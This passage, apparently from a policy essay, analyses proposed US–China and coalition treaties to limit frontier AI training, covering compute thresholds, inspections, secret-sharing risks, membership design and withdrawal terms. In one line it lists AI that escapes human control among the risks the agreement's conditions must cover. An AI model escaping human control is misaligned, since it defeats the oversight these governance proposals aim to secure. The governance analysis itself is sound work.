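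The US–China treaty has a gap here too, because its council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site or a member can be found in breach. The United States and China could therefore each block an inquiry into itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification, using intelligence and whistleblowers as well as inspectors at declared training runs. Any member with credible evidence could also take "protective actions" without asking the council. If the United States or China cheated, the penalty would then be the threat of sabotage or attack by a nuclear-armed rival. This might deter deliberate cheating, but it would be extremely dangerous if the evidence were wrong.

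**Tightening the standard.** Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed has fallen by about two-thirds each year. A limit left unchanged for two years would therefore allow models that would have needed about nine times as much computation when the limit was set.

The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. That many chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a secret training run would take about 100 weeks to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. If algorithms kept improving at the past rate, a developer who started two years later could build an equally capable model on the same chips in about 11 weeks. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but such research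 is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

Their treaty has the fastest procedure for tightening limits. The director-general can lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country can therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval. If the lower limit instead stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, a government that wanted to weaken the standard would have to persuade its rival. Both might find that too much power to give an international official, though they might accept it for six months at a time.

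Under certification, countries could write laws that refer to the organisation's current standard, so that each revision would take effect without new votes in their parliaments. The coalition would probably rely on American orders. The June order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly these can take effect, but American orders do not restrict training in China.

### Using each test for a different decision

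A mixed design could base the agreement's entry into force on capacity, membership on verified conduct, and access to sensitive information on trust. China could then join if inspectors verified its conduct, though other members would share less with it because of its form of government. The Netherlands would still have to undergo inspection despite its good reputation.

The treaty would take effect only after the United States and China had both joined. It would be simpler to name the two countries, or to require every state with a developer above a certain level of capability, than to use a formula based on shares of computing power. Founders might prefer such a formula because it is neutral, as the Montreal Protocol's was with shares of consumption, but it would work badly for AI. On Epoch AI's figures, countries other than China hold about 90% of computing power, so the threshold would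 have to be above 90% to make China's entry necessary. The United States and China hold 82% between them, so the treaty would then also need states with nearly half of the remaining 18%.

Members would next judge each applicant on what inspectors found. They could grade its laws and its regulator's enforcement separately, and renew membership each year. An accused member would have no vote on its own case. Members could suspend its benefits while keeping its obligations in force, as the Financial Action Task Force did with Russia. The founders could also let a large majority tighten technical limits and require unanimity only to loosen them, which would avoid the deadlock that vetoes have caused in the supplier groups.

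Trust would affect only access to information. All members would learn whether a model had passed its tests and would receive warnings about serious incidents. A smaller group could share methods for protecting model weights from theft, or details of tests that reveal how to build a weapon. Belfield's tiers for the allied project could serve this purpose, with access based on security instead of money.

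| State | Role in the mixed design |
|---|---|
| United States | Its entry is needed for the treaty to take effect, and its laboratories face inspection |
| China | The same, but with less access to American security information |
| Netherlands | Controls sales of chipmaking machines and probably has wide access to information |
| Emirates | Gain chips for data centres that admit inspectors, with limited access to information |
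| India | Can join before its data centres are built and have them inspected as they open |

Under this arrangement, a state that refuses inspection does not become a member, but if that state is the United States or China, the treaty never takes effect. The founders could reduce the harm from delay by starting the less sensitive work early. While the two largest powers negotiated inspections, testing institutes in the most willing states could compare methods and chipmakers there could register chips, as in Belfield's first phases.

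### Weak verification and exposed secrets

The mixed design depends on inspectors who can tell whether a state is following the rules. They can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they may miss a smaller one. Suppose a country has 200 buildings that could hide a banned training run, and inspectors can make 20 surprise visits a year, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If one building hides a run and inspectors choose at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it in a year. Intelligence and whistleblowers would improve the odds, but members would still expel or admit states on incomplete evidence.

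Inspectors must also determine whether the model inside the building is dangerous, which is harder than finding the building because the science of testing is still weak. A state could pass every inspection and still release a model with a harmful ability that nobody had thought to test for. An unreliable certificate might be worse than none if it led other governments to be less vigilant.

Better inspections create a second problem by exposing developers' secrets to inspectors. Under the US–China draft, developers would have to report all their training code and data before a monitored run. Inspectors could not take away storage devices, but they could remember an idea. Trager and colleagues give the example of a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient. A company that revealed it to an international regulator would risk exposing it to competitors and hostile governments. States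 are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA in this way.

Trager and colleagues would protect secrets by having national regulators deal with the companies, so that the international organisation saw much less. The IAEA has persuaded governments to share intelligence by limiting access to a few staff and punishing leaks. These precautions help, but the United States would still have the most to lose from exposing its methods to China and the most reason to doubt a Chinese regulator's word. An agreement that satisfied one of these concerns could easily fail on the other.

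The United States could reasonably choose to keep its lead and work only with allies. That would protect more secrets, but it would leave Chinese developers free of any shared limit, and the lead is short, at about seven months according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The mixed design is better if partial inspections would catch most serious violations. If they would catch very few, the United States would expose its methods for little in return, and the case for the allied coalition would be much stronger.

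American and Chinese inspectors could start by counting chips and measuring electricity use at declared data centres, which would reveal little and require no access to code. These inspections would show whether each government kept its word about access, but not whether a model was safe. If the first visits went well, inspectors could move on to training runs.

### Talks between the United States and China

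The American and Chinese leaders met in 2026, and by July their governments were preparing official talks on AI, according to The Next Web. These talks are the most important channel for any treaty that needs both countries. But preparing for talks is far from agreeing to inspections, and Finke describes efforts towards an international agreement as "still in very early stages".

The two countries could still reach an agreement despite the American-led pact of November and their disagreements at the United Nations dialogue. Governments often negotiate limits with the rivals they fear most. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

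The two governments could begin their talks by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and how to warn each other about one, instead of starting with a ban on training. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full treaty in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. Such measures would give each side some evidence about whether the other keeps small promises, though they would not amount to a safety regime.

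### How an agreement would end

A government deciding whether to join will also want to know how it could leave. Finke examined the treaties that most resemble a limit on AI, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None specified what had to be achieved before the whole treaty could end. Most of their provisions on ending dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

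Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should be required before relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

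A fixed term could make entry easier for China and the United States, because neither would be accepting a permanent limit based on today's poor understanding of the risks. But developers that expected the agreement to expire could spend its last year preparing for a much larger training run. The danger might then rise sharply when the limits ended.

Finke would let a member leave after four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The period is shorter because a country outside the regime might obtain enough chips to catch up. Members would want to respond before that country finished its data centre, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke would remove the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Wide membership therefore gives members less reason to insist on an easy exit,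 because fewer capable states remain outside, a benefit that the models of club size leave out.

The vote on an extension also makes late admissions risky. Finke's plan requires all members to agree, although it mentions letting a smaller group decide instead. If everyone must agree, a country admitted in the fourth year could end the agreement a year later by refusing to extend it. Founders could avoid this by letting new members vote on extensions only after several years of successful inspections.
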